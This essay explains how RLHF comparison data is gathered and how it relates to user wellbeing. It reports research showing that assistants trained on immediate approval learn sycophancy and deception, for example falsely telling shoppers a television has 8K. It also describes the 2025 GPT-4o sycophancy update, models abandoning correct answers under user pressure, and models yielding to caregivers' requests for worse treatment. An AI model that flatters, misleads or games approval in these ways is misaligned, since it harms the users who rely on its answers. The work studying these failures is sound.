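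Suppose the grass-counter asks an assistant to plan a year of counting grass. A hedonist would want to know whether he enjoys it, while a desire theorist would just draw up the schedule. An objective-list theorist would suggest mathematics. Sumner would ask whether his satisfaction was informed and his own, and London and Heidari would check that he was free to do something else. The theories also differ on false comfort. If the student's essay is weak and she will never learn why she lost, praising it makes her life better according to hedonism and worse according to any list that counts deception as bad.

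Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, want AI systems to actively support human flourishing, and they respond to disagreements about what flourishing is by letting users decide for themselves. Some might choose a system that simply follows instructions, and others one that supports their long-term development. This avoids imposing one theory on everybody, but it isn't neutral, because it gives great weight to the person's own say, which a hedonist would value only as a means to pleasure.

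| Account | What counts as evidence about the student's good | How much her own say counts |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | how she feels over her whole life | as a useful but fallible report of her feelings |
| Desire theories | what she wants, especially for her life as a whole | a great deal, though she may misdescribe her wants |
| Objective lists | whether her life contains the listed goods | little, unless the list includes autonomy or she has to want the goods |
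| Needs | what harms people who go without it | little on whether she has a need, more on how to meet it |
| Authentic happiness | whether she is satisfied, informed and judging for herself | it decides, unless there is reason to doubt it |
| Value fulfillment | what she values, and whether it suits her and she achieves it | a great deal, though her emotions can count against a value |
| Capabilities | what she is really able to do and be | little on the minimum, but it decides how she uses her options |

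## What does a comparison between two answers record?

The accounts of wellbeing differ on whether the student's good lies in her feelings, her wants, her values or her opportunities. The people who compare answers for AI developers usually know none of these things about her. How useful a reward model's scores are to her depends on what these judges had in mind when they chose between answers.

### From a prompt to a score

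Suppose the prompt is her request for a scholarship essay, and a model writes two answers, a finished essay (A) and an outline with advice on drafting (B). A judge picks one. That choice can reflect only a difference between the two answers. If both had been finished essays, a judge who thought she should write the essay herself could not have shown that by picking one.

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) call the differences between answers in a dataset its *measurable preferences*, and the differences that predict the judges' choices its *expressed preferences*. They compared two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, whose judges were given the same instruction to start conversations about values. In PRISM, 21 models wrote answers independently, and the answers differed mainly in style, tone and whether they engaged with the question. In Community Alignment,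 a single model wrote four answers at a time with deliberately diverse values, and the answers differed in substance, such as whether they gave concrete steps or advice about mindset. The way the developer generated the answers therefore partly determined which preferences the judges could express.

The reward model reads the prompt and one answer and gives the answer a score, r. The usual formula for predicting a choice from two scores is the Bradley–Terry model:

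P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

P(A over B) is the probability that a judge picks A. This is the noisy-choice formula that researchers use to infer goals from behavior, with two options and β set to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 for A gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Adding 10 to every score wouldn't change these predictions, so a high score alone doesn't show that an answer is good.

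Training adjusts the scores to reduce a loss, averaged over all the comparisons:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The loss is close to zero when the chosen answer scores much higher than the rejected one, and large when it scores much lower. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and adjust the assistant directly, using the same formula. The loss depends on the two answers and which one the judge chose, and has no term for the judge's reason.

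### A hundred judges

Let 100 judges compare the essay with the outline. Fifty ask which answer fits the request better, 30 pick the one they enjoy more as they read, and 20 ask which would be better for the student in the long run. The first two groups pick the essay and the third picks the outline, so A wins by 80 to 20. If g is the gap r_A − r_B, the average loss is

−0.8 log σ(g) − 0.2 log σ(−g)

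This is lowest when σ(g) = 0.8, which makes g = ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39.

The same 80 to 20 split, and the same fitted gap of 1.39, could also come from 100 judges who all go by fit to the request, if 20 of them read carelessly and pick the outline by mistake. Those 20 votes would then be errors, whereas in the earlier case they contained information about the student's longer-term good. The reward model can't distinguish the two cases, even with a million more judges in the same proportions.

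### What developers tell the judges

Developers can narrow the range of standards judges apply by telling them what to look for. OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is an early example. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The contractors had to work out what the user intended and skip prompts where the task was very unclear. Under the instructions for the final evaluation, a helpful answer should, among other things, answer the question users "meant to ask, even if they mis-asked it". In borderline cases, judges were to ask themselves which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant who was trying to help them with the task.

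These instructions aim at the user's intention, a target that Ouyang and colleagues say they chose for simplicity, citing Gabriel's list of alternatives. But customers had written most of the prompts, and the contractors couldn't see how the answers would be used. A contractor who read the student's request would know nothing about her interview. The priorities also changed during the project. Contractors put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when they labeled the training data, but usually did the reverse in the final evaluation. The same contractor could therefore prefer one answer in the first task and the other in the second, even if her own views hadn't changed.

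The instructions given to judges can also have side effects. Ouyang and colleagues asked judges to reward answers that were modest about what the model knew, and they suspect this is partly why their model sometimes hedged on simple questions.

In Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers wrote their own messages and picked the more helpful and honest of two answers at each turn. In a separate task, they tried to provoke harmful answers and picked the more harmful one. The researchers told them that lying isn't helpful but otherwise let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that variety would make up for looser control. The workers did little fact-checking and often preferred answers with web links that didn't work. They could also indicate how strongly they preferred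 an answer, but the researchers dropped the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally.

A crowdworker who typed the student's request would be judging an answer to her own message, but she would have no scholarship to win or interview to prepare for. Bai and colleagues found that when they trained a reward model only on helpfulness comparisons, its predicted probabilities closely matched how often workers picked each answer. Such a model can predict workers' choices accurately and still be a poor guide to what the student needs.

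The workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers about 63% of the time, and OpenAI's contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. In the invented example of a hundred judges, two picked at random would agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), whether the 20 dissenters had a different standard or were careless. Agreement rates like these therefore fit either explanation.

Developers still pay people to compare answers, but they now also collect judgments from users. On LMArena, a website for comparing chatbots, users type a prompt, read two answers and vote. Many chat products have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which record a verdict on a single answer. These users know what they meant by their question, but nobody tells them which standard to apply.

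Other AI models increasingly judge the answers. A developer can give an AI judge a rubric (a list of points to check) or a set of written principles. A principle can specify a level, for instance by telling the judge to put the user's long-term interests ahead of what pleases her now, but the judge would still have to guess those interests from one conversation.

### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a judgment but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the judge's identity, the day of the week or the standard the judge had in mind. They prove that a reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss ranks answers by *Borda count*, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a judge prefers it to another answer. The proof assumes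 unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

This matters once there are more than two answers. Suppose the model has also written a list of general writing tips (C), and 60 judges rank the answers by the student's request while 40 rank them by the student's longer-term good. The first group ranks the essay first, the outline second and the tips last. The second group ranks the outline first, the tips second and the essay last.

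| Answer | Beats the essay | Beats the outline | Beats the tips | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay (A) | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Outline (B) | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Tips (C) | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The outline gets the highest score, although 60 of the 100 judges prefer the essay to it. Fitting the formula to these numbers puts the outline about 0.3 above the essay, which predicts that 58% of judges would choose the outline over the essay. If the model had not written the tips, the essay would have scored highest. So the level that an assistant serves can depend on an answer that no judge ranks first.

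Borda count also ignores how much each choice matters to people. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains an assistant to help high school students with college admissions. The company asks users whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Most of them are well off and would rather read something else, so the assistant learns to leave it out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of users lose 1 point in wasted time by reading the information and the other 20% gain 50. Users then gain 9.2 points on average, but 80% of the comparisons go against including the information. The same can happen with one person's choices. If the student prefers finished text on four evenings out of five, her comparisons won't show that the fifth evening mattered more than the other four together.

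Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are. They also point out that ignoring intensity has an advantage, since it stops a few judges with extreme preferences from deciding everything. They find that the reward model does rank answers by average benefit if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to the value of every answer. Carelessness may add roughly this kind of variation, but a standard that regularly favors outlines does not.

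They tested the effect on Anthropic's data, in which about half the comparisons concern helpfulness and half harmlessness. They trained one reward model on each half and a third on both, with no label for which question the judge had answered. Then they had the models score pairs of answers to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer higher in 52.4% of cases and the harmlessness model in 3.7%, but the harmlessness model did no better than chance at identifying the more helpful of two ordinary answers. The combined model scored the harmful answer higher in 25.1% of cases, a compromise between the two standards that neither set of judgments expressed.

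### Good as an answer and good for her

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people are wrong to call these comparisons users' preferences. A judge who says which answer follows the instructions better is making a *goodness-of-a-kind* judgment, a judgment about how good something is as an example of its kind. A restaurant critic can call a dessert excellent without thinking that a diabetic reader should order it. Likewise, a contractor can rate the finished essay as the better answer without wanting it or believing that it would improve the student's life.

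*Elicited preferences* are whatever the judges express during data collection, while *welfare preferences* concern a person's own life. Both can differ from what someone prefers all things considered. For example, users who say they would enjoy an assistant that writes copyrighted stories have not considered whether that would be fair to the copyright holders.

If this is right, a reward model can be a reasonable guide to good answers in the setting where the judges worked, but it is unlikely to show what a person wants across different parts of her life or over several years. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think RLHF already trains assistants to meet standards such as helpfulness and uses preferences only as data about those standards.

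Their description fits InstructGPT well, because its contractors were judging answers to other people's requests. It fits LMArena less well, because a user who votes there may be applying a standard or may just like one answer more. A paid judge who is asked which answer is more "helpful" may also guess about the person's life instead of judging the answer, as the 20 judges who picked the outline did. One dataset can contain judgments against a standard, personal likings and guesses about people's lives.

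### Judges without a preference

A judge may also have no view at all. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion. According to Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, when the political scientist Philip Converse asked people the same questions months apart, they often gave essentially random answers. Ghafouri and colleagues suspect that something similar happens when developers collect judgments about values, and they sort such judgments into four types.

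They searched PRISM for examples and found 44 cases in which the same person had given the same model's identical answer to an identical prompt scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale.

| Type | How the judgment comes about | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | the judge has no view but has to give a score | a friendly reply to "Hello" got 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | the judge forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 | 14 |
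| Measurement artifact | the judge misreads the task or the answer | a reply that merely repeated the prompt got 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine preference | the judge has a real view, which may still be unsettled | a reply that agreed with a political statement got 63 and 85 | 1 |

The search selected inconsistent scores, so the table doesn't show that most judgments in PRISM lack an underlying opinion. Among 683 pairs of nearly identical items, 19.9% had scores that differed by 15 points or more, though the share was about 55% in a wider pool of similar pairs. The sorting also took some interpretation, because PRISM shows people several models' answers to their opening message, and the same greeting might score 100 beside a poor reply and 50 beside a better one.

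A second test used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer various prompts. For pairs of prompts that meant the same thing in different words, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. There were only three such pairs of prompts, and one researcher judged them equivalent.

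Ghafouri and colleagues also report that leaving out the most inconsistent raters flips the majority's harm label for 18.6% of prompts and shifts average ratings by 13 points. But the 13 points are the difference between the more consistent half of the raters, who were stricter, and the less consistent half. Leaving out the less consistent half would shift the overall average by only about half as much. It is also unclear how the 18.6% relates to a more detailed count in the same paper, which lists 17 prompts whose labels flip when groups of five raters come only from the more consistent half, and 11 when they come only from the less consistent half.

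The measure of inconsistency is also open to doubt. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within one theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary in random groups of that person's ratings. But prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how dangerous they are, so someone who carefully separates mild requests from serious ones could look less consistent than someone who rates everything about self-harm as very harmful. This could help explain why the "inconsistent" raters were more lenient.

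Defenders of RLHF can accept a good deal of instability in judges' choices. A judge who picks A in three contexts out of four has a weak preference for A, and a reward model can learn it. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often the right way to treat constructed preferences, and that judges probably do have stable views when one answer is clearly better. They object to treating a non-attitude as a weak preference, because there is no preference to learn. They leave open whether removing such judgments would produce a better reward model.

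Retesting could tell the two invented groups of judges apart. The 20 who had the student's future in mind would pick the outline again, and most of the 20 careless ones would switch. But a judge who always goes by the student's request and a judge who always goes by her longer-term good would both pass every test of consistency. Ghafouri and colleagues make the same point about the word "helpful", which may mean informative to one judge, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. To find out which standard a consistent judge is using, researchers have to look at what the judge chose or ask.

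### What drives the choices

Movva and colleagues study the content of the answers by representing the difference between the two texts in each pair, across seven datasets, as a list of numbers. They train a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rewrites each difference as a combination of about four of 32 possible features. A language model describes each feature in words, and a regression estimates how much the feature changes an answer's chance of being chosen when length is held constant. Predictions based on these features achieve 67% of a full reward model's improvement over guessing.

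The datasets reward different things. On LMArena, headings, lists and bold text raise an answer's chance of winning by 19 percentage points, and refusing a request lowers it by 31. In Anthropic's data, judges prefer answers that refuse violent or illegal requests. Asking a clarifying question instead of giving direct advice lowers an answer's chance of winning there by 7 points, and expressing uncertainty lowers it by 14. Jokes improve an answer's chances on LMArena and the discussion site Reddit but reduce them in Anthropic's data. Developers often mix such datasets, and a model trained on the mixture receives contradictory signals with no indication of which dataset each came from.

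One feature closely resembles the student's case. When people in Community Alignment asked for a piece of writing, some answers were in prose and others gave an outline or a template. Judges leaned against the prose on average, but they differed more on this than on any other feature except whether an answer used paragraphs or bulleted lists. The reason isn't clear from the result. Some may have wanted to do the writing themselves, and others may have found an outline easier to take in.

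The motive behind a pattern like this is easy to misread. In the same dataset, answers that stressed environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win, but this probably doesn't mean the judges opposed it. Most of the judges (75%) placed themselves at the political center or on the left, and when Movva and colleagues read the examples, they concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to those prompts. A reward model could still learn to penalize it on prompts where it is relevant.

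*Inverse Constitutional AI* takes a related approach, searching for a short list of written principles that lets a language model reproduce the judges' choices. The list can expose biases in the data, but principles that predict people's choices may not be the ones they had in mind. When judges in Community Alignment explained their choices, 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one feature that Movva and colleagues found in the pair of answers, compared with 33.3% for features picked at random.

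### Recording the level

The simplest remedy is to ask judges which standard they used. If each of the hundred judges had noted this, a developer could train a separate reward model for each standard and see that the essay wins on two and loses on the third. InstructGPT's contractors already did some of this. Besides giving each answer an overall score from 1 to 7, they answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it followed the instruction or made things up. The questions closest to the user's wellbeing were whether the answer gave harmful advice or encouraged self-harm.

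Judges can also explain a choice by saying what mattered to them. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, people compare individual features as well as whole options. Someone who says she prefers a mushroom for its color and shape suggests that its weight doesn't matter to her. Similarly, a judge who said she picked the outline because it would prepare the student for questions would tell the developer much more than her choice alone.

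Separate scores then have to be combined. Suppose the essay leads the outline by 2 points on fit to the request and by 1 on momentary liking, but trails it by 3 on longer-term good. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the essay scores 0.7 higher overall, but with weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, it scores 0.7 lower. Whoever chooses the weights is in effect choosing the level at which the assistant defers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest letting the weights vary with the context, or letting the user select a mode, but they regard this as stitching together solutions to several narrow problems.

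More detailed criteria can also make the data worse. In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had an AI judge assess answers under six different sets of instructions and trained an assistant on each set of judgments. The assistant trained on scores from 0 to 9 for individual answers averaged 43.45 out of 100 on five benchmarks. The one trained on comparisons between pairs, for which the judge used detailed guidelines and explained its verdicts, averaged 40.33. The benchmarks mostly test skills such as reasoning, coding and following instructions, so the result is a reason to be wary of long checklists. It doesn't show what would happen if a judge had to say whose interests an answer served and over what period.

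For existing data without labels, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose training the reward model to estimate a range of scores for each answer. A wide range suggests that judges were applying different standards. On Anthropic's data, the share of variation that the answers themselves could explain was 0.89 for the helpfulness comparisons and 0.77 for the harmlessness ones, but only 0.53 for the two combined, so the method detected the mix of standards even without labels. Judging each answer by the low end of its range reduced one model's preference for harmful answers from 32.1% to 13.4% without making it worse at recognizing helpful ones. In the student's case, scoring this way would penalize any answer that some judges strongly disliked, whatever their reason, and might rule out both the essay and the outline.

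Developers can also correct the data by hand. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on 1,000 LMArena comparisons in which users had most clearly favored an unsafe answer over a refusal. A reward model trained on the corrected data picked the safe answer in 46.2% of test cases, up from 8.9%. Guessing would give 25%. The model's other abilities hardly changed. Few people would object to that correction. But a developer that reversed every vote for a finished essay because it thought outlines were better for students would be replacing the judges' opinion of what is good for a student with its own.

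A less intrusive option is to make the scores easier to interpret. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a reward model whose scores depend on features people can inspect, such as one that responds to privacy and respect and another to calculation and code. A developer could check whether any of the model's features respond to what a user learns or how she will fare later.

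Even a carefully labeled judgment is limited by what the judge knows. A contractor who doesn't know about the interview can tick "longer-term good" and pick the outline, but that choice rests on a general belief about students. The student will know much more after she faces the committee, but the judges usually choose long before then, within minutes of reading the two answers.

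## What happens when an assistant is trained on immediate approval?

A judge who compares two answers has to guess how each would turn out, often relying mainly on the assistant's own words. If an assistant tells the student that her essay is sure to win, she will probably expect to win and rate the answer highly. Training on such ratings can reward an assistant for raising people's hopes, whether or not its answers help them.

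### Rating advice before and after a purchase

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied this problem with assistants that advise shoppers. They measure how well things go for a user after the conversation as

U = Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t)

Here r(s_t, a_t) is how good it is for her to take action a_t in situation s_t, and the sum covers the steps that follow the conversation. The factor γ can give later steps less weight. Nobody knows U when the conversation ends, so a judge in ordinary RLHF has to rely on foresight, meaning the U she expects given her current beliefs, which the assistant has just influenced. In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), a language model simulates what the user does next and what happens as a result, and the judge sees this outcome before rating the conversation. The simulation may contain mistakes, but it doesn't use the assistant's claims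 as evidence about the product, so the assistant gains nothing by making false ones.

In the shopping task, each shopper needs a particular feature and can buy one of three products or none. The assistant sees every product's features and price, while the shopper has to ask about them. She scores 0 if she buys nothing and −1 if her purchase lacks the feature. If it has the feature, her score is the price of the cheapest product with that feature divided by the price she paid.

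Suppose she needs a television with 8K resolution and none of the three has it. If the assistant says so, she buys nothing and scores 0. If it falsely says that the cheapest one has 8K, she buys it expecting to score 1 but scores −1. The false answer therefore rates 1 point higher than the honest one if the judge goes by expectations, but 1 point lower if the judge has seen the television.

Liang and colleagues used a large language model, Llama 3.1 70B, to play the shoppers and judges and to simulate the outcomes. They collected 11,000 comparisons for each of three tasks (shopping, choosing a restaurant and choosing an online course) and used them to train smaller models. When the judges rated conversations immediately, the shoppers' satisfaction rose during training while their true utility fell below zero. One assistant trained this way claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when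 neither did. When the judges rated with hindsight, satisfaction and utility rose together, and the assistant trained on those ratings said that no television on the list had 8K.

They then recruited 200 people and assigned half to an assistant trained with RLHF and half to one trained with RLHS. Each person received a shopping requirement, asked the assistant about the products, decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return their purchases.

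| Measure | RLHF | RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after deciding (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction in hindsight (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who saw only the first row would find almost no difference between the assistants and slightly favor the one that left people worse off than if they had bought nothing.

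Among people who used the RLHS assistant, those who gave higher immediate ratings also tended to get higher true utility. Liang and colleagues found no significant correlation among people who used the RLHF assistant. This fits Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it a target. Satisfaction was a fair sign of benefit until training pushed the assistant to produce it by any means available.

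The shopping task is unusually well suited to feedback given in hindsight. A television either has 8K resolution or doesn't, the researchers chose the requirement, and the shopper could not check the assistant's claims before buying. No single feature of the student's essay shows whether the help was good, and the effects of that help may take years to appear. Liang and colleagues concede that a simple simulation may not capture such chains of events. Their models were also small, and the judges in training were language models.

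### What users approve of in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations people had with Claude in one week of December 2025. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, so they mostly measured the *potential* for each kind of disempowerment.

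| Kind of potential | Mild example | Severe example |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | the assistant leaves a mistaken statistic uncorrected | it confirms a delusion about a government plot |
| Distorted value judgments | the user occasionally asks its opinion on values | she trusts only its ethical guidance |
| Distorted actions | she asks whether to send a message now | she hands over many decisions in different parts of her life |

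One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. More than 95% of the second model's ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a fairly loose standard on such a short scale.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would still be about 76,000 a day for a service with 100 million daily conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common when people discussed relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than when they discussed software (under 1%). Distorted beliefs mostly came from the assistant agreeing with what the user already thought, and seldom from invented facts. In the typical case of distorted action, the assistant wrote a complete message to a partner or relative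 and the user sent it unchanged. Some users came back upset and said things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

Sharma and colleagues checked whether users liked such conversations, using a separate set of more than 500,000 that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-ups than the average conversation, for all three kinds. Approval was also above average where users had visibly adopted a false belief, but well below average where their actions or value judgments had actually gone against their values. That drop is partly a result of the method, which detects such cases mainly when the user expresses regret. But it suggests that approval falls once people notice the problem, and people who come to believe something false usually don't notice.

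These figures can't show that users preferred the disempowering answers, because nobody offered them an alternative. Each thumbs-up or thumbs-down applies to a whole conversation, and few people give one. Someone might approve of a long conversation about her divorce because it comforted her, but have no view on the passage where the assistant called her husband a narcissist.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model would pass this pattern on to an assistant. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and used a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to select the best of several answers. Selecting from more answers imitates harder training because the reward model's scores shape the result more strongly. The share of disempowering answers hardly changed. The reward model therefore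 neither favored these answers, as users apparently did, nor penalized them. The prompts were artificial and the model that graded the answers was inconsistent, so the test could have missed a small effect in either direction.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. It had used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings directly in training the update. The new version was noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning it told people what they liked to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

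Researchers had described sycophancy in language models by 2023, and OpenAI had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. According to OpenAI, it combines several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The other changes involved memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial when tested separately.

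Users' approval also influenced the decision to release the update. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version, and the results of OpenAI's standard tests looked good. Some expert testers reported that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update based on the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision. The trial might have caught the problem, but it relied on much the same kind of evidence as the training that had helped cause it.

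OpenAI calls its assessment early, says only that the changes "may have played a part", and gives no figures for how much weight the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had. It doesn't report retraining the model without them, which would have been the most direct test. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on its user forum, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about a model's behavior block a launch even when users' reactions are good.

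### Advice that takes the user's side

The GPT-4o episode shows that users can like a sycophantic model at first, but it doesn't show how the model affects them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured those effects in three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized what they had done. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it over eight rounds with an AI model that the researchers had set up to either endorse or criticize their actions.

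People whose model's responses supported them in the live chat were afterward more convinced that they had been right, by about 1 point on a 7-point scale, and less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship, by about half a point. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, at 1.5 to 2 points for conviction and 1 to 1.5 points for willingness to repair. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support.

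Yet across the experiments, participants rated the quality of the supportive replies 9% to 15% higher. They also trusted the supportive model more, and in the live chat they were 13% more inclined to use it again. Many called it "objective" or "fair". Telling participants that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less, but the reply influenced their judgment of the dispute just as much.

Cheng and colleagues compared support with disapproval and had no neutral condition. Part of the difference may therefore come from people disliking criticism, and part of the change in their judgment may come from the critical model's answers persuading them. In the live chats, nobody outside the conflict knew who had been at fault. A person who is less willing to apologize isn't necessarily worse off, because she may have had nothing to apologize for, or the friendship may have been bad for her. The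 experiments are stronger evidence that supportive answers change people's judgment than that they harm the person who asked.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, included a neutral model and followed people for longer. They assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Those with an AI had twelve conversations with it over three weeks, on topics such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Ibrahim and colleagues chose situations in which the user was considering something that might be unwise, so that agreement might do harm.

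People who used the sycophantic version felt more understood in each session, found the conversations more helpful and were more inclined to act on the advice. By the end, they were nearly as likely to turn to the AI for personal advice as to friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than people who used the neutral version (5.51 versus 5.70 on a 7-point scale), probably because other people seemed less understanding by comparison.

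The sycophantic version had no significant effect on most of the later outcomes, including how much time people spent with others, how understood they felt by them, how open they were to being wrong and how good they felt overall. So its approval ratings suggested benefits that people didn't get, but three weeks of flattery did little measurable harm. Longer use might do more harm, or people might get used to the flattery.

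### How models from 2026 respond to pressure

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models from the GPT-4o period and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When readers of a forum had voted that the writer of a post was to blame for a dispute, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. Newer models haven't improved steadily. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) gave three generations of Google's Gemini models average sycophancy scores of 1.43, 1.83 and 1.48, where higher is worse.

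*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models from 2026 with a simulated user who is sure of a mistaken belief. A language model plays the user and responds to each answer with a new argument, for up to 25 turns. Half of the 200 opening questions rest on a factual error, such as the idea that traffic lights detect cars by their weight, and half on a stereotype. A tested model fails if it states the mistaken belief as true in its own voice.

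| Model | Factual errors, 5 turns | Factual errors, 25 turns | Stereotypes, 5 turns | Stereotypes, 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

The factual figures include between 2% and 8% of questions that a model got wrong from the start. Claude Sonnet 5 judged all the answers, including its own, and a human checker agreed with 88% of a sample of its verdicts.

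The models often gave in even though their written reasoning still contained the right answer. This happened in 50% to 89% of the analyzed failures where researchers could read the reasoning. DeepSeek V4 Pro resisted for eleven turns on the traffic lights. In its reasoning on the twelfth, it described agreeing as a lie and planned to add a correction, but it then agreed without one, a failure that better knowledge would not have prevented. Few real users argue for 25 turns, so the table measures how models behave under extreme pressure, not how often they mislead people. It also can't establish what caused the tendency, since training on approval is only one possibility.

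### When someone else bears the result

In the cases so far, the person who approved of the answer also lived with its consequences. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) uses 450 cases in which a caregiver asks on behalf of a patient. The cases are based on clinical guidelines and involve a parent asking about a child, an adult asking about an elderly parent, or an owner asking about an animal. In one version of each case, the caregiver just asks what to do. In another, with the same medical facts, the caregiver keeps asking for a worse treatment for up to five turns.

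The models usually began with good advice. Among the cases it had answered well at first, GPT-5.6 Sol later gave inappropriate advice in 3.9% when the caregiver had no stated preference and in 33.9% when the caregiver wanted the worse option. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 19.3% and 70.2%. In one conversation, Claude Sonnet 5 offered an unnecessary acid-suppressing drug for a baby who was spitting up, while listing the medical objections to it.

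Mishra and colleagues then took 112 of the eldercare cases and had either the patient or the patient's adult child ask for the worse option. If the models had been deferring to people's authority over their own lives, they should have yielded more to the patients, who are entitled to accept a risk to themselves. But the request raised the rate of inappropriate advice by 35.4 percentage points when it came from the patient and by 33.4 when it came from the child, a difference well within the margin of error. The models also asked caregivers what the patient wanted, or suggested finding out, in only 12.6% of the answers in which their advice first became inappropriate.

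The size of these effects is uncertain. Two medical trainees reviewed 60 of the conversations. In the subset that allowed a comparison, they found that the caregiver's preference raised the failure rate by 20.0 and 16.7 points, while the AI judge found an increase of 46.7 points for the same conversations. The cases are also simulated, and real caregivers may give way when a doctor objects.

Ratings are especially poor evidence in such cases. A parent who wanted the drug and got it may be pleased both that day and a month later, when the baby has stopped spitting up, even though the baby would have stopped without it. The baby, who took the drug, can't give a rating. Hindsight would help only if the rater knew what happened to the patient and what would have happened without the drug.

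### When approval is right and hindsight is wrong

Immediate approval still provides some useful information. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and the ratings from shoppers with the honest assistant tracked how well they did. People can also judge some results immediately, such as whether a paragraph they wanted shortened is now shorter.

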